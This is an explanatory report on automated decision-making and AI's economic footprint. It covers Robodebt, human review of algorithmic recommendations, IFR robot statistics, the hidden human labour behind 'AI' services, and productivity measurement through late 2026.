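Robodebt, which began in 2015, was the Australian government's programme for recovering overpaid benefits. People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks, but the tax office had only their yearly income. The programme divided this by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. For example, a student might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year (A$19,500 in total), then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The programme would calculate an income of A$750 for every fortnight, treat the A$750 as undeclared income in the fortnights she was on benefits, and claim back part of her benefits.

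None of this involved learning from data. Officials had used income averaging before, but staff had checked discrepancies, for example by contacting employers. The new scheme removed most of those checks and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that officials had ignored or concealed legal doubts from the beginning.

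In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check, and not having Dutch nationality raised a person's risk score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials then demanded full repayment from thousands of families, often over small errors. People rather than the model decided on these harsh penalties, and the courts upheld them for years.

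Robodebt gave far more authority to far simpler software. A program's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much it can harm the people whose cases it handles.

### What a human reviewer adds

Most organisations respond to criticism of their software by pointing out that a person reviews its output and makes the final decision. The value of this review depends on how often reviewers disagree with the software and whether they are right when they do.

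Staff who can overrule these programs rarely do. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019). Some had too little time, and others feared having to justify the change to a supervisor. At the US insurer Cigna, company doctors used a program that compared each claim with a list of accepted diagnoses. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the system a simple way to speed up payment. A doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the program effectively decided these claims.

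When reviewers depart from a recommendation, the results are often worse. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15 percent longer once companies used the test. But managers who more often hired lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones had staff who left sooner, which suggests that many of these exceptions were mistakes or favours.

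Judges' decisions to override an algorithm are harder to evaluate, because researchers can see whether released defendants misbehave before trial but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges who were assigned similar defendants more or less by chance. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

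Neither study shows that reviewers are useless. Both measure reviewers' decisions against the outcome the software was built to predict, and a judge may also care about other things, such as who will look after a defendant's children. The algorithms in both studies were also working properly, whereas *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to display wrong risk scores for some families. Without being told about the fault, staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had information from the call itself and could tell when a score made no sense.

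A bias that looks like an ordinary recommendation is much harder to notice. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one, but they followed a severely biased AI's preferences about 90 percent of the time. They were not hiring for their own company, and might have been more careful if they had been.

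Human review therefore seems to work best against large errors, when the reviewer has information the software lacks and enough time to use it. A reviewer who sees only the software's data and its recommendation is unlikely to improve on that recommendation.

### Settled before anyone approves it

All of these studies cover cases that a person looked at, but ranking and filtering software can decide other cases before anyone sees them. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and interviews five people. If she ignores the order within those 20, a study of her choices would find that she was very independent, even though the software had already rejected 480 people, or 96 percent of the applicants.

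The employer could check the ranking by having her read a random 50 of the 480. If she would have interviewed five of them, that implies about 48 of the rejected candidates were suitable, nearly ten times as many as she actually interviewed. Without such a sample, the employer can see when a highly ranked candidate turns out badly, but not when a rejected one would have done well.

The same thing happens when a model chooses whom to investigate. Officials who check only the benefit claims that a model flags will find some errors there and none elsewhere. If developers then train the next version on these results, it will learn that only the flagged groups make errors.

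### Comparing the sectors

The table rates each sector by how much decision-making authority it has delegated to automated systems. The figures come from the evidence above, but the ratings are judgments because the sources count different things.

| Sector | What people still decide | Best available figure | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance | Critical and ambiguous cases | 2% of AI uses fully autonomous (2024) | Low on average, unknown for lending |
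| US mortgages | Referred applications and final approval | Results missing from public data | Medium to high |
| US car, home and life insurance | Limits and exceptions | 38–48% of pricing and underwriting models automate decisions | High |
| US health insurance | Most denials, at least formally | 52 companies report AI for approvals, 9 for denials | Medium |
| Hiring | Who gets a job, from a shortlist | Over 90% of employers filter or rank by software | High for rejections, low for offers |
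| Robodebt | Disputed debts | About 433,000 people with unlawful claims | Very high |

The ratings would change if they reflected how easily someone can get a decision reversed. Few patients appeal a denial, but those who do often win. Job applicants who never reach the shortlist usually get no reason for the rejection and have nothing specific to appeal, though Mobley could point to the time on a rejection email.

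## Robot counts and the people behind automated services

Robots are easier to count than software because somebody has to build, ship and install each one. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, collects sales data from nearly all makers of industrial robots, and most published robot totals come from its yearly report. But the IFR's headline figure leaves out a lot of automated machinery. Some services, by contrast, look more automated than they are because people do part of the work out of sight.

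### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR defines an industrial robot as a manipulator, typically a jointed arm, that runs under automatic control and moves along at least three axes (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). Its owner must be able to change its programmed movements without rebuilding it, and to adapt it to a different job.

"Automatic control" means only that the robot follows a program for its task, so the IFR's total is not a count of AI systems. It includes, for example, a welding arm that repeats the same path on every car door, which is rule-based and learns nothing.

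The definition excludes several kinds of automation:

- Machines built for one purpose, such as equipment that assembles circuit boards or loads a particular machine tool.
- Automated storage systems that put goods on shelves and fetch them.
- Wheeled robots that carry goods around a warehouse or factory. The IFR counts these separately as service robots. If one of them carries an arm, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot.
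- Arms that a person steers from a distance.
- All software that doesn't control a robot, including everything in the earlier sections on prices and loans.

Nobody counts how many robots are still working, so the IFR estimates the number by adding up the installations of the last 12 years, assuming that every robot stops work at the end of its twelfth year. The exception is Japan, where the national robot association reports the figure. Müller mentions a pilot study from 2000 that suggested an average life closer to 15 years, while some of today's low-cost robots may last less than five. The estimate could therefore be too low for old car plants and too high for factories that buy low-cost robots.

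### Five million robots, most of the new ones in China

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, and the working stock rose 9 percent to 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report, gives more exact figures of 603,000 and 5.08 million. A 9 percent rise to 5.08 million is about 420,000 robots, so the IFR's formula must have removed roughly 180,000 old robots from the count that year, whether or not factories were still using them.

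The table combines the installation figures with robot density (industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees) from IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
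| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | about 603,000 | +11% | 152 |

China accounted for 59 percent of new robots. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), its electronics industry installed 96,400, and its carmakers and its metal and machinery industry each installed almost 79,000. That is about double the US total for all industries.

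China's share of working robots is smaller because its boom is recent. It had 2,027,000 at the end of 2024, double the number three years earlier, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That was about 43 percent of the world total. Even if China retired no robots in 2025, its share can't have passed 47 percent. The EU had about 712,000 at the end of 2025, and Japan had 450,500 at the end of 2024, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

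Humanoid robots get the most publicity but hardly affect these totals. Таралеж reports that about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Some only gathered data for training AI models, and carmakers testing humanoids typically had fewer than ten each.

### How China fell from third place to twenty-second

Robot density depends on the number of workers as well as robots, and the worker count used for China was badly wrong. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea leads world in industrial robot adoption* (2024) reported that the IFR put China's 2023 density at 470, third in the world. That figure was based on a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million, according to IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*.

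Michael's blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated* traced the figure of 37 million manufacturing employees to a yearbook estimate that missed many private companies. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. Dividing the same number of robots by 105 million gives a density of 167 robots per 10,000 employees.

In April 2026 the IFR adopted new Chinese labour data and put China at 166 robots per 10,000 workers, in 22nd place. This is close to Michael's 167 partly by coincidence, because the IFR's figure is for a later year, when China had more robots. With 2,027,000 robots, a density of 166 implies about 122 million workers, close to the census total including the self-employed.

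China's reported robot density fell by almost two thirds when the basis of calculation changed, although no factory had removed a robot. On the new basis, density still rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to IFR's *Roboterdichte*, and China has climbed to 19th. Density can also rise if a country loses factory workers and buys no robots, so a high figure is weak evidence that robots replaced anyone.

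### Robots per firm and robots per parcel

The US Census Bureau counts firms that use robots rather than the robots themselves. In the 2019 survey behind *Automation and the Workforce*, about 2 percent of firms used robots, but those firms employed roughly 16 percent of workers. The definition included robots in service industries, so a warehouse that used them could be counted. Like the survey rates for AI, both figures reflect only whether firms use the technology, not how much they use it.

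Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. Most of its robots are low vehicles that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to an employee, who picks out the item. These vehicles count as service robots under the IFR's rules, so most of Amazon's fleet is not included in the 5 million. IFR (2026) reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Because Amazon builds its own vehicles, figures based on suppliers' sales may miss them.

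Herrera (2025), in the Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Is on the Cusp of Using More Robots Than Humans in Its Warehouses*, reports that robots assist "in some way" with about 75 percent of Amazon's deliveries. A parcel counts if a robot brought the shelf to the picker, even if people then picked, packed, loaded and delivered it, so robots' share of the labour could be far lower than 75 percent.

The average Amazon site had about 670 employees, the fewest in 16 years, according to the same article. This is better evidence of intensity, though some of the fall reflects Amazon's many small delivery depots, which never needed as many people as a large warehouse.

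Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033, according to internal documents reported in the New York Times (Weise, 2025). Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team. Jobs a company never creates are hard to find in statistics because nobody is dismissed.

### Estimating the effect on American jobs

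*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. No robot counts existed for individual zones, so the paper estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its industries.

For each industry they took the national growth in robots per thousand workers, less the growth to be expected simply because the industry was producing more. They then weighted the industries by their share of the area's employment before most of the robots arrived:

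exposure = sum over industries of (earlier share of local jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers)

Suppose the number of robots grew by 10 per thousand workers in car manufacturing and by 0.1 in everything else. An area with 20 percent of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 2.08. An area with 1 percent in car plants has an exposure of about 0.2. The calculation uses earlier job shares because later ones might already reflect the robots' effects.

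American factories may have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as a shortage of workers or a slump in US car sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the growth of robots in the same industries in five European countries to isolate the part of US robot adoption that came from better technology.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population with a job by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77 percent, relative to less exposed areas. The national effects were smaller because cheaper goods from an area with many robots benefit people elsewhere. Nationally, the share of people with a job fell by 0.2 points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.42 percent.

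The local estimates are more reliable than the national ones. Comparing areas can't detect an effect that reaches all of them equally, so the national figures depend on a model of trade between areas. The data were also coarse. Müller notes that until 2010 the IFR's figures combined the United States with Canada and Mexico. To protect suppliers, the IFR still classes a robot as "unspecified" when fewer than four companies sold that type.

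Even if each robot still eliminated 3.3 jobs, the 38,500 installed in the United States in 2025 would mean about 127,000 lost jobs, less than a tenth of one percent of US employment. The real number is probably lower, since some of those robots replaced old ones. This calculation covers only industrial robots, and the 3.3-job estimate predates generative AI and most of Amazon's robots.

### Germany and China

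Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar exposure measure for Germany from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs there too, by about two jobs per robot, or 275,000 in total, according to an earlier version of the paper. But new service jobs fully offset the loss, so total employment did not fall.

The German researchers followed individual workers through social security records. People already employed in exposed plants were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different and better job. Companies adjusted by hiring fewer young people, so a count of dismissals would have shown almost none of the change. Some young people went to university instead of starting an apprenticeship.

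Germany's works councils and unions push companies to retrain staff, which may explain part of the contrast with the United States. German factories also export much of what they make and build many of the robots, which adds jobs that American areas didn't gain. Neither study tests these explanations directly.

Evidence from China is especially relevant now that most new robots are installed there. *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2025) combined the same kind of exposure measure with a survey that interviewed the same families repeatedly in the 2010s. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure (roughly the gap between a typical area and a fairly heavily exposed one) reduced employment by 7.5 percent and hourly earnings by 9 percent. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours, and some older workers retired early. These effects are large and come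 from years when China had far fewer robots, but they can't be compared directly with the American estimate, which is per robot rather than per standard deviation.

### Why firms can gain jobs while regions lose them

Studies of individual companies often find that those buying robots hire more people. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) estimated that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 percent on average. Employment can grow at these companies even if robots reduce it overall.

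Suppose two factories in a town employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and takes half of the other's customers. It needs fewer people per product but makes many more products, so its workforce grows to 110 while its rival's shrinks to 70. The town has lost 20 jobs overall, but a study of the adopter alone would find a gain of ten, and one that used the rival as a comparison would estimate that robots added 40.

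Suppose a company that adopts robots adds ten jobs, and a rival in another town loses 30. A regional study that compares the two towns will link robots to job gains, even though the country has lost 20 jobs. If cheaper products lead people to spend more on restaurants and haircuts, those businesses add jobs too, but studies of companies or regions may not connect those jobs to robots.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found this pattern in France. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for about 20 percent of manufacturing employment. These adopters added staff while their competitors lost staff, and industries with more adoption lost jobs overall. The adopters also paid a smaller share of their income to workers.

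The effects differ again outside factories. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that Japanese homes with robots, such as sensors that monitor residents in bed, had more employees and kept them longer. Japan is short of care workers, so a home may buy robots because it can't fill its vacancies. The study can't rule out that better-run homes both buy robots and keep their staff.

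*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40 percent lower in the warehouses with robots, but less severe injuries were 77 percent higher. Data on employment and wages alone would not show either difference. The robots save workers from climbing and walking long distances, but they also deliver shelves faster, so pickers repeat the same movements more often.

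### Work done before and after the software runs

People work behind automated services in two ways. Some prepare a system before anyone uses it, for example by labelling the data it learns from. Others step in while it is running. Only the second kind of work makes the service less automatic, though companies and critics often confuse the two.

Data labelling belongs mostly to the first kind. Perrigo (2023) reported in Time that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. Once trained, the filter could block a message without any of these workers reading it. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for its employees' pay and welfare, and Sama said the $12.50 an hour it received from OpenAI also covered its other costs.

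On social media, software removes most spam immediately, while human moderators judge harder cases, and their decisions become training data. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted about 15,000 moderators working for Facebook, most of them employed by outside contractors.

The pandemic gave a rough test of what such people contribute, and it showed that software could do the work without them, but less well. In spring 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos unreviewed. Removals about doubled, to 11 million in three months. YouTube reversed about half of the removals that users appealed, up from a quarter in the previous three months. It had expected more mistakes and chose to accept them.

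### Checkout-free shops and driverless taxis

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers leave a shop without stopping to pay. Cameras and shelf sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that about 1,000 people in India helped run the system, and that in 2022 they had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 50.

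Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits, in which the software couldn't tell what a customer had bought. Both accounts could be partly true, because a worker who watches a recording to correct a label is also reviewing a sale. It matters more whether the customer's bill had to wait for that review, but neither the 700 figure nor Amazon's "small minority" comes with published data that would settle this.

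Robotaxi companies disclose more. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise, then owned by General Motors, employed about 1.5 operations staff per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, replied that cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time, and Cruise said that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because operations staff can include people who clean, charge and repair cars, and remote staff can help a car often but briefly.

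Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Roughly half worked in the Philippines. Waymo says that the assistants respond when the software requests help, such as checking whether a lane is closed, and that the software keeps control of the driving. If so, the assistants do very little of the work but have some authority when the software requests help. The system saves labour, because putting a human driver in every car would require at least 43 times as many people on duty.

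### Companies accused of exaggerating

Other companies allegedly had little AI to begin with. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. Nate claimed its AI could complete a purchase on any website. According to the indictment, its actual automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders. Nate had dismissed similar earlier press reports as baseless.

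Presto Automation sold voice software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company disclosed in 2023 filings that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 percent of orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors about how much the product reduced the need for human workers. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

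Stories about fake AI can be exaggerated too. When the British start-up Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, a claim spread online that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. Former staff told Orosz (2025), who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that this was untrue. The company openly employed developers to build customers' apps, and a small separate team worked on AI tools. The more serious allegations concerned inflated revenue.

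In a broader check, the investment firm MMC Ventures (2019) reviewed 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found evidence that AI mattered to the product at only about 60 percent of them. Some had never claimed to use AI, but other websites had listed them as AI companies. The survey predates ChatGPT and models that any start-up can rent, so the share with some real AI is probably higher now.

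### What this does to estimates of automation

A restaurant that bought Presto's product could truthfully say in a survey that it uses AI. Measures of whether businesses use AI can therefore be correct, but hidden labour makes them misleading about how much work the AI does.

When 70 percent of orders involve human help, the software may still do much more than 30 percent of the work. Suppose each order takes two minutes. If a worker spent 20 seconds on each order that needed help, she averaged 14 seconds across all orders, and the software did 88 percent of the work. If she had to follow each of those orders from start to finish, the software did 30 percent. Companies rarely publish how much time workers spend on orders, although they must know it to pay their contractors.

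Employment statistics can be wrong in a different way, by making offshoring look like automation. If a restaurant in Ohio replaces a cashier with a voice system and a worker in Manila does half of her former work, US data show one job fewer and a restaurant with AI. A researcher comparing restaurants would attribute the whole loss to automation. W. Brian Arthur described moving work into software as offshoring it to a virtual country, but half of this job has moved to the Philippines.

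## What productivity, jobs and incomes show

If AI already did a large part of the economy's work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast, employers should need fewer people, or workers should be getting a smaller share of income. National statistics cover all three, but they are totals that don't show what caused a change, and they miss some kinds of output, so even a large change could be hard to detect.

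### What the national accounts miss

GDP adds up spending on final goods and services. It leaves out intermediate inputs, which businesses use up in making something else, because the price of the final product already includes their cost. Suppose a bakery pays $1,000 a year for software that forecasts demand. The payment adds $1,000 to the software company's contribution to GDP and subtracts $1,000 from the bakery's. If better forecasts let the bakery sell $5,000 more bread from the same flour, GDP rises, but the accounts record the gain under baking, with no link to AI.

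Much digital output goes to other businesses. In 2013, other producers used 75 percent of US computer manufacturers' output and over 40 percent of the output of the information and computer services industries, according to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016). When these products help a business produce more, GDP includes the gain but doesn't show its cause.

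US statisticians value software that a company builds for its own use at what it cost to make, mostly wages, because nobody sells it. They record a pricing model that took two engineers a year to build at roughly the engineers' pay, even if it earns the company ten times as much. If a coding assistant lets one engineer build the same model in a year, recorded investment roughly halves.

Government output gets similar treatment, so a tax office that handles twice as many returns per clerk may show no productivity gain. The main US productivity series avoids this problem by leaving out government, charities and households. It covers private business outside farming, which makes up about 76 percent of GDP, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

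GDP also misses free services, as Arthur pointed out. It has never included consumer surplus, which is the difference between what someone would pay for a product and what they do pay.

The last gap is in measuring quality. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to separate growth from inflation. If a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the model becomes twice as useful, the price of a given amount of help has halved, and real output should double. But if the index records no change in price, measured output doesn't change either.

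### How much output would have to be missing

US output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Some economists suspected that the slowdown was partly an illusion, because GDP didn't count the benefits people got from smartphones and social networks. These gaps in GDP are real, but Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked whether they are big enough to matter.

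Syverson first worked out what GDP would have been without the slowdown. On his preferred series, quarterly productivity growth had dropped by 0.324 percentage points. Compounded over 43 quarters (1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15), GDP in 2015 would have been 15 percent higher. The missing output came to $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the average American would have had to receive $8,400 a year in uncounted benefits that did not exist in 2004.

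He then compared this sum with published estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet. Most were below $150 billion. The largest, which values the time people spend online, came to $842 billion, less than a third of the missing sum. It relied on very generous assumptions, such as counting 10.8 hours a day as leisure worth $21.90 an hour.

The digital industries were also too small to account for the missing $2.7 trillion. Their value added, meaning sales minus the cost of inputs, grew by 64 percent after inflation between 2004 and 2015, but it would have had to grow by about 380 percent (Syverson gives 440, which doesn't match his own inputs). Syverson repeated the calculation with total revenue, to allow for gains that other businesses make by using digital products as inputs. Revenue would have had to triple, but it rose 40 percent.

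The slowdown also did not seem to be tied to digital technology. It appeared in 29 of 30 countries, and was no larger where more households had broadband or where technology industries made up more of the economy.

Syverson's data end before generative AI, but the same arithmetic applies to claims of a large hidden AI economy. If AI had already raised true US output by 10 percent without the statistics showing it, about $3.1 trillion a year would be missing from a GDP of roughly $31 trillion, or some $9,000 per person. That is more than 20 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn worldwide. A ratio that high across a whole economy is hard to believe, even though people can value a product far above its price.

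### The productivity J-curve

A different measurement gap could still hide the early effects of AI. Companies that adopt a major new technology have to redesign their processes, train staff and fix what goes wrong. This work has lasting value, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

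In an invented example, a company's staff work 100 hours a year and produce 100 units. For two years, they spend 5 of those hours reorganising the business around AI. Each year of reorganising raises the output of an hour of normal work by 0.02 units from the following year on. In the table, the value of the reorganisation is the output the company gives up to do it.

| Year | Normal hours | Hours reorganising | Output counted | Output with new assets | Growth counted | True growth |
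|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 96.9 | 102 | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 104 | +7.3% | +2.0% |

Because total hours stay constant, output and productivity grow at the same rate. The official statistics show the company becoming less productive in year 1 and booming in year 3, although much of the year 3 jump comes from staff returning to normal work. An economist with only these data might wrongly judge AI a failure in year 1 and a spectacular success in year 3.

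Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate these hidden assets. If companies that buy $1 million of computers typically become worth $3 million more, investors presumably see another $2 million in training and new processes. In a later version of the paper, they use this method to estimate that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The slowdown Syverson studied was 1.5 points a year, so this would explain perhaps a fifth of it. The part due to AI was "small but growing".

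Share prices are an unreliable measure of hidden investment because they also rise when investors expect monopoly profits or are too optimistic, a particular concern during an AI boom. The theory also lets optimists explain any period of weak productivity by saying that the gains are still to come. Factories took a generation to reorganise around electric motors, so five disappointing years would prove little. But the theory does predict that productivity growth will eventually accelerate, and if it never does, the hidden investment was wasted or never existed.

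### Acemoglu's calculation

Economists can also estimate the gain from the bottom up, starting with individual tasks. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which gives the economy-wide gain from many small improvements:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy become 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources.

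Acemoglu takes his inputs from other researchers' studies of generative AI and computer vision. AI could technically affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In experiments, AI cut the labour cost of a task by an average of 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so total costs fall by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year figure to under 0.53 percent because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may help less with harder ones.

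The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table keeps his 19.9 percent and changes the other two.

| Share of exposed tasks automated | Share of all tasks | Gain with a 14.4% saving | Gain with a 28.8% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (Acemoglu's figure) | 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 19.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

Even a gain of 5.7 percent over ten years is only about 0.56 percent a year, which is noticeable but well short of an economic revolution. A larger gain would require AI to affect many more tasks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework to a wider range of occupations and projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035.

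Workers' reported time savings suggest that Acemoglu's figure may already be out of date. In the surveys described earlier, workers said generative AI saved about 2.2 percent of all work hours in early 2026. If labour is 53 percent of costs, that saves about 1.2 percent of costs, nearly twice what he allowed for a whole decade. Either workers overestimate the hours they save, or they keep some of them as free time, or his inputs were too low. The last is quite plausible, since the experiments he relied on used early chatbots and the agents of 2026 can do much more.

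A more basic objection is that the formula only covers cheaper ways of doing existing work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses its most important channels in a sentence. According to the essay, if deep learning let more scientific fields make progress by spending money on computing, that alone could double productivity growth. Multiplying tasks by savings leaves out new drugs and materials. This is a good objection about the next ten years, but it matters less for the present because discoveries made with AI in 2026 will take years to reach production.

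### The Iceberg Index

Many alarming figures about AI and work measure only the first of Acemoglu's inputs, the share of tasks AI could affect. One example is the Iceberg Index, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 32,000 skills used by 151 million American workers with what over 13,000 AI tools can do. It weights the skills in each occupation by how important they are, how common they are and how far AI can automate them. Computing and technology jobs, where AI is already visibly at work, account for exposure worth 2.2 percent of US wages, or about $211 billion. Adding administrative, financial and professional work, where the exposure is less visible, raises the figure to 11.7 percent, or about $1.2 trillion.

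The 11.7 percent figure is an estimate of how much of the country's work AI could do, not how much it already does. A skill counts as automatable if a tool exists that a language model could use for it, whether or not any employer has bought that tool. Suppose half the value of a financial analyst's work lies in processing documents, and AI tools can handle 60 percent of that. Her exposure is then 30 percent, so if she earns $100,000, she adds $30,000 to the index, even if her firm has banned AI. Chopra and colleagues say the index doesn't predict job losses or how quickly companies will adopt AI.

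Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 1.7 percent if companies automated every exposed task (11.7 percent of tasks) with a 14.4 percent saving. If they automated only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, the gain would be 0.4 percent.

Income, GDP and unemployment explain less than 5 percent of the differences in AI exposure between places. Chopra and colleagues take this as proof that traditional statistics miss the AI economy, but the result would be the same if most of the exposure had not yet led to actual use of AI.

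### US productivity up to late 2026

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Asharq Al-Awsat's *إنتاجية العاملين في الولايات المتحدة تقفز 3.6 % خلال الربع الثالث* reported that economists had expected 2.8 percent, and that economists and policymakers still hoped for large gains from AI spending.

A single quarter's figure means little because productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Productivity was up 2.1 percent from a year earlier. It grew 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.

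The timing doesn't fit AI very well. Growth was strongest in 2024, when the Census Bureau's AI adoption rate was only about 6 percent, and it has slowed while adoption has spread. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, attributes part of the growth since 2022 to recovery from a slump that year, when companies hired heavily and productivity fell. AI could still have contributed, and its contribution could have grown while the recovery faded.

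Reports from workers and executives give a rough idea of how much AI could be adding to productivity growth. Workers said AI saved them 2.2 percent of their hours in early 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. If they turned all the extra time into output, AI would have added at most 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth that year. Executives reported an average gain of 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 points a year, and nine in ten saw no effect.

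An effect of that size would be hard to see in data that change so much after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent and later raised it to 2.1 percent. According to another of its releases, in March 2026 it also raised productivity growth for 2024 and 2025, because it lowered its estimate of hours worked and left its output figures unchanged. That revision and the addition of the fourth quarter of 2025 together lifted average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. That 0.2-point increase is about three times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's yearly contribution.

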